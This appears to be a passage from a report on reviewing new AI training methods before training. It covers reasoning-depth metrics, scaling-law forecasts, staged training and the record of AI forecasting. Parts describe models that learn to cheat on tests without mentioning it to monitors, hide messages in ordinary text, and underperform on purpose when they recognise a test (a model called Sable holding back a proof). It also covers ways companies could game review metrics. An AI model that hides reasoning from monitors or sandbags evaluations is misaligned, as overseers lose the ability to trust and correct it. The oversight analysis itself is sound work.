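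The result for recurrent depth depends on whether the loops replace layers or add to them. Schwethelm and colleagues' four-loop model had two layers at the start, a block of four that ran four times, and two at the end, for 20 rounds of calculation. The ordinary model also had 20, so the depth was about the same. If a company instead kept all 16 of the ordinary model's middle layers and ran them four times, it would get 2 + 16 × 4 + 2 = 68 rounds, or 3.4 times the depth. Both depth measures can distinguish these designs, but a list can't, and the compute multiplier doesn't measure depth.

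A new reward doesn't change the circuit, so it doesn't change the result of either calculation before training. Sheffield and colleagues designed NLS depth this way deliberately. They count written reasoning as readable even if reinforcement learning penalizes length so severely that the text becomes gibberish, because otherwise nobody could determine the depth until the run ended. They argue that legible reasoning will be easier to preserve in models with low depth, and that companies should track monitorability separately. A novelty trigger based only on depth would therefore miss the short reinforcement learning runs for which counting compute also works worst.

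### Predicting which rewards damage readable reasoning

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2026 that could help with the third case. It divides the reward into two parts. One depends only on the model's output, for example whether its code passes a set of tests. The other depends only on the written reasoning, for example whether a monitor finds anything suspicious in it. The reviewer then asks whether text that earns a high reward can also be an honest account of the reasoning that the output requires. There are three possible answers:

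- **The rewards conflict.** A model can pass the tests by cheating, but loses points if it writes about cheating. To score well on both, it has to cheat without mentioning it. The framework predicts that its reasoning will become less monitorable.
- **The rewards are independent.** The model earns extra points for writing in capital letters. It can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS", so monitorability should stay about the same.
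- **The rewards are aligned.** The model earns points for sound reasoning steps, which also help it reach the right answer. Monitorability should stay high or improve.

The team trained models on two tasks: inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't, as the framework predicted. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty caused a conflict because the model switched to abbreviations that a monitor couldn't interpret reliably. Models were also harder to train with conflicting rewards, which suggests they have a fairly strong tendency to write down what they are doing. This may explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on written reasoning without making it less honest.

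The classification is useful for a review before training mainly because it needs no trained model. A reviewer could ask for every reward that depends on the written reasoning and look for conflicts. But a penalty for writing about cheating creates a conflict only if cheating earns reward, so beyond the reward formula, the reviewer also has to know whether the practice tasks contain loopholes, which companies often discover during training.

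The framework has been tested on only two fairly simple tasks, and it assumes that the model's reasoning starts out honest and that the model needs it to solve the task. It may also underestimate the effect of rewards that depend only on the output. Sheffield and colleagues cite evidence that penalties on a model's final answers can also affect its written reasoning, so a run might damage monitorability even if no reward applies directly to the reasoning.

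### Distillation and designing to the metric

A model with a low NLS depth can still learn from one with a high depth. Suppose a company trains a full-bandwidth transformer, has it write millions of solutions, and trains an ordinary model to imitate them. The ordinary model's depth doesn't change, because the rule allows text from other models as training material. Sheffield and colleagues allow this so that ordinary distillation doesn't make every model count as opaque. But they warn that the student might pick up skills it couldn't have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They recommend that companies disclose whether they have distilled from a high-depth model. A change log could record the depth of every teacher, though a company that trained on another firm's outputs might not know the depth of the model that produced them.

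Any measure that triggers a burdensome review gives companies a reason to design around it. Sheffield and colleagues describe a model that converts its vectors into long passages of text at every step, then converts the text back. Because the passages look like natural language, a careless reviewer might count them as readable and conclude that the depth is low. But if they preserve nearly all the information in the vectors, the model is still reasoning in vectors, and the text only encodes them. The condition that the model must still treat its output as the same kind of data excludes this design, but applying that condition takes judgement, and a subtler version might get through.

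Companies can also lower the measured depth without changing the model. The measurement is an upper limit, so an engineer who spends a month looking for shortcuts in the circuit will get a lower figure than one who spends an afternoon. Redwood's answer is to apply the same shortcuts to the open model used for comparison. The compute multiplier is even easier to influence. A company could run its trials at a scale where the method performs poorly, or report the figure of 0.23 for using ParScale throughout training when it planned to add the streams only at the end. A company could most easily evade a change log by writing a vague entry such as "improved attention", which an outsider can't assess without seeing the code.

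Sheffield and colleagues considered making NLS depth stricter by requiring the written reasoning to stay legible. They decided against it, partly because reviewers couldn't check legibility before training. The requirement would also encourage companies to train models to write reasoning that looks like clean English, which might leave monitors with text that was easy to read but no longer reflected the model's actual reasoning.

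## What small trial runs can and cannot predict

A review before training has no finished model to test, so evidence about the model's abilities has to come mostly from small trial runs. Engineers train several small versions of the planned model, fit a scaling law to the results and extend the curve to full size. Caputo wrote in 2025 that scaling laws had been so regular that regulators could use a run's inputs to roughly predict what it would produce. Extending the curve predicts loss well when the method is familiar, but it is less reliable for scores on particular tasks, and there is little published evidence that small runs can predict how a large model will behave.

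### Extending the curve

The simplest scaling law has three constants:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The constant a sets how far the small models' loss is above E, and b sets how quickly that gap closes as compute grows. The engineers choose the values of E, a and b that best fit their small runs, then put the planned run's compute into the formula.

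*Universal scaling law* (2026) quotes a real example, which Microsoft AI fitted to the family of its large model MAI-Base-2:

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C ÷ 10²²)^(−0.177)

The formula gives a loss of 1.12 at 10²² FLOP and 0.89 at 10²⁴, so a hundredfold increase in compute removes a little over half of the loss above the floor. *Universal scaling law* (2026) forecast MAI-Base-2's final loss to within 0.3% while extrapolating about 130-fold in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a 0.3% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 8%, which is small enough for most purposes. But the forecast also used three early checkpoints (saved versions) from the large run, which a reviewer would not have before training.

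Marin, an open research project, ran a stricter test with its Delphi models by registering its forecast in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run, using 300 times less compute than the run. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the Delphi suite has 81 small runs of up to 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for fitting the scaling law.

The best-known early success was GPT-4, whose performance OpenAI predicted from experiments that used 0.1% as much compute, as Lockwood recounts in notes on supercomputers for AI. In all these cases, the small runs and the large one followed essentially the same recipe.

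### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to use a new method for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. It first compares the new method with its old one in three pilots. Repeated runs of the same method differ by up to 0.02 in loss, because of random starting values and imperfect tuning. If C is measured in units of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the true laws, which nobody at the company knows, are

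old method: L = 1.5 + 0.6 × C^(−0.10)

new method: L = 1.5 + 0.6 × C^(−0.12)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ (pilot) | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| 10¹⁹ (pilot) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ (pilot) | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁴ (full run) | 1.69 | 1.65 |

The differences between the pilots are smaller than the noise, so the engineers would reasonably conclude that the methods are equally good and expect a loss of 1.69 from the full run. It reaches 1.65. The old method would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, since (10⁵)^0.12 = (10⁶)^0.10. The compute multiplier is between about 0.8 and 1.2 in the pilots but 10 at full size. The company has unexpectedly matched the performance of a run at the European threshold.

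The company erred by running all its pilots within a tenfold range of compute and then extrapolating more than 30,000-fold. A reviewer could have asked for a fourth pilot at 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the planned run. It would have given losses of 1.88 and 1.85, a gap wider than the noise.

Some methods change rank as models grow. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes training datasets that look better than others in models with 150 million parameters but worse in models with 1 billion, because the loss falls at different rates.

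### Predicting test scores

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and it usually falls smoothly. A test score can stay near zero and then climb quickly even if the underlying skill improves at a steady pace. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. If all the pilot runs are near the bottom of that range, their scores show almost no trend to extrapolate.

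*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse with scale for at least part of the range. The trend could also depend on small details. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved steadily, while the scores of another group's models rose and fell. The second group's version of the test had fewer answer choices, among other differences.

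The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models, and more controlled experiments have produced better predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. A company controls that ratio in its own pilots, so it may predict scores better than an outsider who compares many companies' models.

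Stanford researchers have also found a way to get information from models that score zero. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give each model some help, such as a worked solution with half the words hidden. Small models can solve some problems with a hint, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints improve. The team then fits one curve to compute and help together. In its simplest form,

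accuracy = σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help, the βs are fitted constants, and σ again converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model working alone.

Researchers tested whether giving models hints improves forecasts from small runs, using Marin's models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until about 10²² FLOP of training compute, and the largest model, at 10²³, scored 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a forecast 13 percentage points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. With hints from a stronger model that had seen the solutions, the forecast was within 3 points. Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

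This is a large improvement. A company could try the method on a hazardous skill such as hacking, perhaps with known attacks as the worked solutions. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested it on mathematics and academic questions, and they only suggest that hints might help predict skills that emerge in long tasks with tools.

The standard law's predictions on GSM8K were too low. So were those of a forecaster in *Meta Models* (2026), which learned from smaller models and underestimated the scores of models with 1 billion parameters by an average of 2.4 points. A reviewer who relied on either would approve a model that turned out more capable than expected.

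### Why a new method is harder to forecast

A company that has trained several generations of models with one method can compare its past forecasts with the results and correct the next one. With a new method, it has small trial runs but no earlier large run to check them against. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes the related point that most techniques for forecasting test scores need either a family of models at several sizes or scores from many existing models, and that neither is available for a new architecture. The company can pay to train the family itself, but it would still have no past large runs to check its forecasts against.

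Pilot results also depend on tuning. Engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found no visible scaling law with 4 combinations of settings at each model size, a visible one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Engineers may have spent years tuning the familiar method, so an untested one can look worse in pilots because nobody has found its best settings. A reviewer should ask how many combinations of settings the company tried for each method.

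Forecasts from even well-tuned pilots become less reliable the further they are extended. Lourie and colleagues' laws extrapolated well over about a tenfold range of model sizes. Beyond that, the forecast depends increasingly on E, the floor, and their estimates of E varied widely between samples of 128 runs from the same experiment. They tested how this affects an old design choice, whether to put a transformer's normalising steps before or after its main calculations. Putting them before worked better at every size they compared. When they extended the curves, it stayed better if they assumed both designs had the same floor, but eventually became worse if they assumed each had its own. They couldn't tell from the pilots which assumption was right.

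Marin's forecast over a 300-fold range of compute shows that extrapolation can work much better than this. But its designers used a standard architecture and knew roughly what the curve should look like.

Some effects don't appear in small runs at all. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over older networks grew with compute. Problems can also emerge with size. The Marin team scaled up a recipe it already knew from 8 billion parameters to 32 billion, only a fourfold increase. Most of the recipe transferred, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the model partway through.

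Loss may also stop being a good guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their architecture, if they learn from the same data. A company that changes its data can't rely on this relationship. It might also fail for some architectures, since ParScale improved coding scores more than its loss would suggest.

The effects of reinforcement learning are even harder to predict, because it can change test scores a lot while adding little compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute has been mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where it keeps rising. Trial runs that cover only pretraining would miss most of that rise.

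The performance of new methods can sometimes be predicted. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to forecast test scores and reports that it also worked on architectures absent from its training data. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But the network needs scores from earlier in the same training run, so it cannot make a forecast before the run starts.

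### Predicting behaviour

The studies above predict what a model can do. A reviewer also wants to know whether the model will stay within its instructions and whether its overseers will notice if it doesn't, but both are harder to extrapolate from small runs.

Tests can miss serious misbehaviour partly because it is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A company that then gives the model a million tasks can expect about 100 incidents. Testers can improve their odds of catching the problem by choosing situations where the model is more likely to misbehave, but they have to think of those situations.

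A small model may also behave well only because it lacks the ability to misbehave. If it can't find a security flaw, the pilot provides no evidence about whether a larger version would exploit one. Similarly, a model that can't recognise a test won't change its behaviour during tests. The ability and the tendency to do these things may both first appear in a model larger than any the pilots tested.

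Pilots probably overestimate monitorability in particular. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. A small pilot has higher perplexity than the full model, so its reasoning is likely to be easier to monitor. A trend from one generation may also not hold in the next, as when Astra's controllability rose unexpectedly.

Small trial runs are more promising for comparing methods. Suppose engineers train models with the old and new methods to the same loss at several sizes. If monitors catch less in the new models at every size, that is a good reason to reconsider the design, and a stronger one if the gap widens with size. The result still wouldn't predict how often monitors would succeed on the full model.

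OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment while its largest planned run was on hold in August, but it did not say how accurately behaviour in small runs had predicted behaviour in larger ones. Without that information, good behaviour in a small run supports moving up to the next size but only weakly supports skipping several sizes.

### Training in stages

If forecasts are unreliable, a company can check them during the run through staged training. It writes down what it expects before the run, trains to a set point, tests the model and continues only if the results meet conditions fixed in advance. Reviewers approve the first stage and the conditions for later ones, so they don't have to decide everything at the start, when they know least.

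The stages can be separate models. Before its run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the company in the invented example could train complete models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³. At 10²², the old method's scaling law predicts a loss of 1.80, but the new method would reach 1.76. After using about 1% of the compute planned for the full run, the company would know that its forecast was wrong.

If each model uses k times as much compute as the one before it, the smaller models together cost about

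1 ÷ (k − 1)

of the final run. Tenfold steps add 11%, fourfold steps add 33%, and doubling each time adds 100%, as much as the final run itself. Smaller steps leave less room for a surprise, but a company would resist paying for the whole run twice.

The company can instead pause one large run at set checkpoints, which adds no training compute but leaves expensive chips idle while staff test the model. Five three-day pauses would lengthen a 90-day run by a sixth. Letting training continue during the tests avoids the delay, but the results then apply to an older version of the model.

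Mid-run results can also mislead. Engineers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so an unfinished model looks worse than a finished one trained with the same compute. To account for this, they can lower the learning rate early on a copy of the model and test that, or compare the run with the expected shape of the whole loss curve. Bergsma and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling with Collapse* that the loss curves of efficiently trained models of different sizes coincide after rescaling, and that a departure from the shared curve is an early sign of a fault in training. For a new method, engineers would have to work out the expected shape from pilot runs of that method.

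A staged plan might pause the run under any of these conditions:

- The loss is lower than forecast by more than the usual difference between repeated runs.
- The model scores higher than forecast, by a set margin, on a test of a hazardous skill such as hacking.
- Monitors catch a smaller share of staged misbehaviour than they did with the last approved model.
- The loss curve departs from its expected shape.

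The first condition covers a lower loss, which engineers would normally welcome, because it means that the method is more powerful than the company thought when it chose its safeguards. A pause would give reviewers time to make a new forecast and decide whether those safeguards are still adequate.

How well the start of a training run predicts the rest depends on the kind of training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. A forecast that repeated the last value shown would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves but 0.43 on reinforcement learning rewards, where the best conventional curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. No forecaster could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail.

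Showing the forecaster related runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%, but a new method lacks such runs. A good description of the method can partly make up for this. In one small experiment, a change to the code took effect only after the observed part of the run. Two language models that read a description of the change correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs. Predicting that the current leader would stay ahead was correct 46% of the time. This suggests that reviewers should see the details of a new method as well as its early results.

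Models need monitoring between checkpoints, because a model with access to tools can do damage at any time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. The company aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limits how long an incident can continue, but a model that can attack other computers could still do a lot of damage in an hour.

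Tests at checkpoints also miss whatever their designers didn't think to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions. Because the model was persistent, it had more chances to do something unwanted than a short test would have given it.

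A model that recognises a checkpoint test could also perform badly on purpose, as Sable did when it held back a proof. Better test design can reduce this risk, but reviewers would still be relying on the model's behaviour during tests. Feakins and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers rely on design decisions throughout development as well as on test results, and suggest that AI companies consider the possible harms of a new architecture before developing it. If a design might hide a model's reasoning, the company would need to decide before the first stage whether to build it, because later tests might depend on seeing that reasoning.

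## How past jumps in method compared with forecasts

Forecasters outside the AI companies have usually known about an important new method before its big success, but they have been much worse at predicting how much it would improve results and how soon. In the best-documented cases, the improvements came roughly three to ten years earlier than forecast. This gives some support for reviewing new methods early, but part of the error had nothing to do with method, and people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true.

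### Image recognition in 2012

In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, has measured how far ahead of the trend it was. The best entry in 2010 mislabelled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and the best in 2011 about 25.8%. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. If the error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, the 2012 winner would have been at 23.4%, so AlexNet was 7 points ahead:

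7 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 3 years of progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also puts AlexNet three years ahead of the earlier trend, or four years if the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the error and six if it is fitted to the reciprocal. The last two are probably better measures, because the last few mistakes are the hardest to remove. But none of the figures is precise, because the trend is based on only two earlier contests.

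The closest thing to a dated public forecast is for a different test, CIFAR-10, which uses tiny images. In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, labelled 400 of them by hand and got about 94% right, while the best program got about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Karpathy expected 80% to be hard to beat and thought 85–90% might be possible. By 2015 the best programs had reached 95%, and Karpathy added a note calling the prediction "way off".

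AlexNet used an old method. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and researchers had used such networks to read handwriting in the 1990s. In June 2012, a few months before the ImageNet result, a conference paper reported 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a group of deep convolutional networks. Anyone following the field could have seen that the method worked on small images. It was still unclear whether it would work on ordinary photographs in a thousand categories, and few people guessed how well it would.

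### AlphaGo

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year by extending the trend in program strength. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a mid-ranked professional, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, about eight years sooner than both men had forecast.

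On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance of a program beating a Go professional went from 30% before news of the Fan Hui match to 90% after it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The question covered only 2016, so someone who expected a breakthrough within a few years could reasonably have given a low probability for that year.

Even after the Fan Hui match, forecasters misjudged how AlphaGo would do against Lee Sedol. One Go player, Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but was very unsure how much AlphaGo had improved since October. It had improved a great deal. In a poll on the same forum, seven people picked the right score. Forecasters may then have overcorrected, though one match is limited evidence. With three games left, the 73 people who answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any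 of the three games remaining?* put the chance at 25%, and Lee won the fourth game.

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, thought a machine could beat the best Go players within about ten years. He was nearly right about the date, but he expected the machine to search through moves much as Deep Blue had. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which play out many random continuations of a game, would have a significant role. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo search, guided by deep networks. A forecast can therefore be good on the date and still lead a reviewer to watch the wrong programs.

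AlphaGo's two main techniques were both public by the end of 2014. Monte Carlo search was standard in Go programs, and two research groups had trained convolutional networks to predict experts' moves. Outsiders underestimated how well the two would work together. Scientific American reported that AlphaGo had won all but one of 495 games against the best existing programs, so DeepMind had strong evidence of a jump in playing strength before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, but it didn't publish that evidence until three months after the match.

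### GPT-3 and the mathematics results of 2022

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Its design was almost the same as that of GPT-2 from the year before, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI had published a scaling law in January 2020, and GPT-3's loss was close to what the law predicted, but the law didn't cover what the model could do. With a few examples, GPT-3 got nearly every two-digit addition right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half.

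Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of this ability before GPT-3, so outsiders' accuracy can't be scored. The case is still useful because the surprise came mostly from the model's size. GPT-3 would probably not have set off a novelty trigger unless the trigger counted every large increase in scale as a new method.

The forecasting record improves from August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest on four AI tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The forecasts for June 2022 were:

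| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Labelling images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in 2025, so progress was three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results had been far into the right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that experts, including himself, had also underestimated progress. The gap had widened by the end of 2024, when the best score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), compared with a Hypermind forecast of 31% for that year.

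But as the last row of the table shows, models got better at resisting deliberately altered images more slowly than forecasters expected. This result is much less well known than the one on MATH.

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, and Google published enough detail to separate the causes. PaLM, the large language model it started from, scored 8.8%, which was below the forecast. Google then trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and prompted it to write out its steps, which raised the score to 33.6%. Generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. The extra training used 26 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for PaLM, so it took about 3% as much compute.

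The forecasters were roughly right about what a bigger model would do, but they missed the effect of better data, written reasoning and repeated attempts. The MATH test's creators had expected progress to need better algorithms as well as larger models, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. They were right about the cause, but hardly anyone expected the improvements within a year. The voting technique wasn't published until March 2022, so the forecasters of August 2021 could not have known its results.

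### Reasoning models and the 2025 olympiad

Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1. That November, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems on which the best models scored about 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored about 24%. This doesn't refute Tao's prediction, because he was talking about the hardest problems and o3 mostly solved easier ones. But o3 raised the best score on the whole test about twelvefold within weeks, using a method that had been public for three months.

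Forecasters then adjusted quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, at 40% against a result of 40.7%. At least some of the forecasters probably knew about o3 when they answered, which gave them a first large result to extrapolate from. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. Hacking is also the ability that caused most of OpenAI's trouble in 2026.

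The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for school students. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The best earlier forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, and 89 experts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 and the domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Their median dates for a gold medal were 2035 and 2030, respectively.

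Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test. The experts had assigned the actual outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters had, so a strong general record at forecasting evidently did not help much with AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, including those on other subjects.

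In February 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the Sable story, put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 above 16%, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress, put it below 8%. The result counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, since both forecasters thought a gold medal unlikely.

The method, large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning, was not public until 2024. By the time of the competition it was well known, and Google DeepMind had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024 with a system that wrote its proofs in a formal language. The tournament's forecasters anticipated neither the method nor its effect, but they could not change their forecasts after October 2022, and making a new forecast in early 2025 was much easier.

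### The date for latent reasoning

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Unusually, it gives a date for a method as well as for its effects. In March 2027, a fictional company's best model starts feeding its vectors back in as input, as Coconut does, and gains a long-term memory made of vectors.

No leading company was known to have done this yet. According to the scenario, this was because the performance gain was too small to make up for the slow training, which is also the problem with Coconut. The scenario forecast that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, because researchers would find better techniques and companies would do more of their training after pretraining.

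The Information published its report about Astra on 1 September 2026, six months before the date in the scenario. The forecast was too slow if the recurrent depth described in the article counts as the scenario's technique. But recurrent depth falls far short of that technique, which let the model reason at length without writing anything, so on a strict reading the forecast is still open.

The reasoning in *AI 2027* has held up well so far. The full-bandwidth transformer, published in 2026, avoids the slow training that the scenario named as the obstacle, though only in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *AI 2027* also acknowledged that it could be wrong and that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English.

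Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an explosion in AI capabilities, but his median had already moved to 2028. By contrast, *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that models would still reason in text and that most people would agree progress had levelled off. The first prediction may yet prove right, since Astra still writes out much of its reasoning, but by late 2026 hardly anyone could say that progress had levelled off.

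### Eighteen months of forecasts

The widest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts are among the most useful because they came with numbers. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. Models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

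Other forecasts on the panel were closer. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median of $225 billion may be too high. Forecasters mostly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

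Forecasts of mathematics research were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted rapid progress of this kind. The AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

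Leaders of AI companies were the main group to err in the other direction, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher verdict. By September 2026 it had settled five bold predictions and marked four as missed. Three of those came from company leaders:

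- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. The one success was the olympiad gold medal. A low score is expected because the site picks the most prominent predictions. It also marks a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that never did. The site's score is therefore compatible with Todd's rule. Based on both, a reviewer assessing a model before training could treat a company's public statements about it as a reasonable guide to direction and add up to a year to the stated date.

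*AI 2027* did well by comparison. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

The table brings the main cases together and separates knowledge of the method from knowledge of its effect.

| Jump | Forecast beforehand | Outcome | Method public at the time of the forecast? |
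|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 | Karpathy, April 2011: perhaps 85–90% on CIFAR-10 | 95% by 2015 | Yes |
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years | Under two years | Partly |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI's scaling law, January 2020: loss only | Loss close to forecast, abilities not forecast | Yes |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, August 2021: 12.7% | 50.3% | Partly |
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | Tao, November 2024: hardest problems safe for several years | Whole test went from 2% to 24% | Yes |
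| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median: 40% | 40.7% | Yes |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold | No |
| Latent reasoning | *AI 2027*, April 2025: March 2027 | Limited form reported in September 2026 | Yes, in small models |
| Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | Partly |

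The cases marked "Partly" vary. For AlphaGo, both ingredients became public within months of Coulom's guess. In the last row, reasoning models were public but teams of thousands of agents were not.

### How common large jumps are

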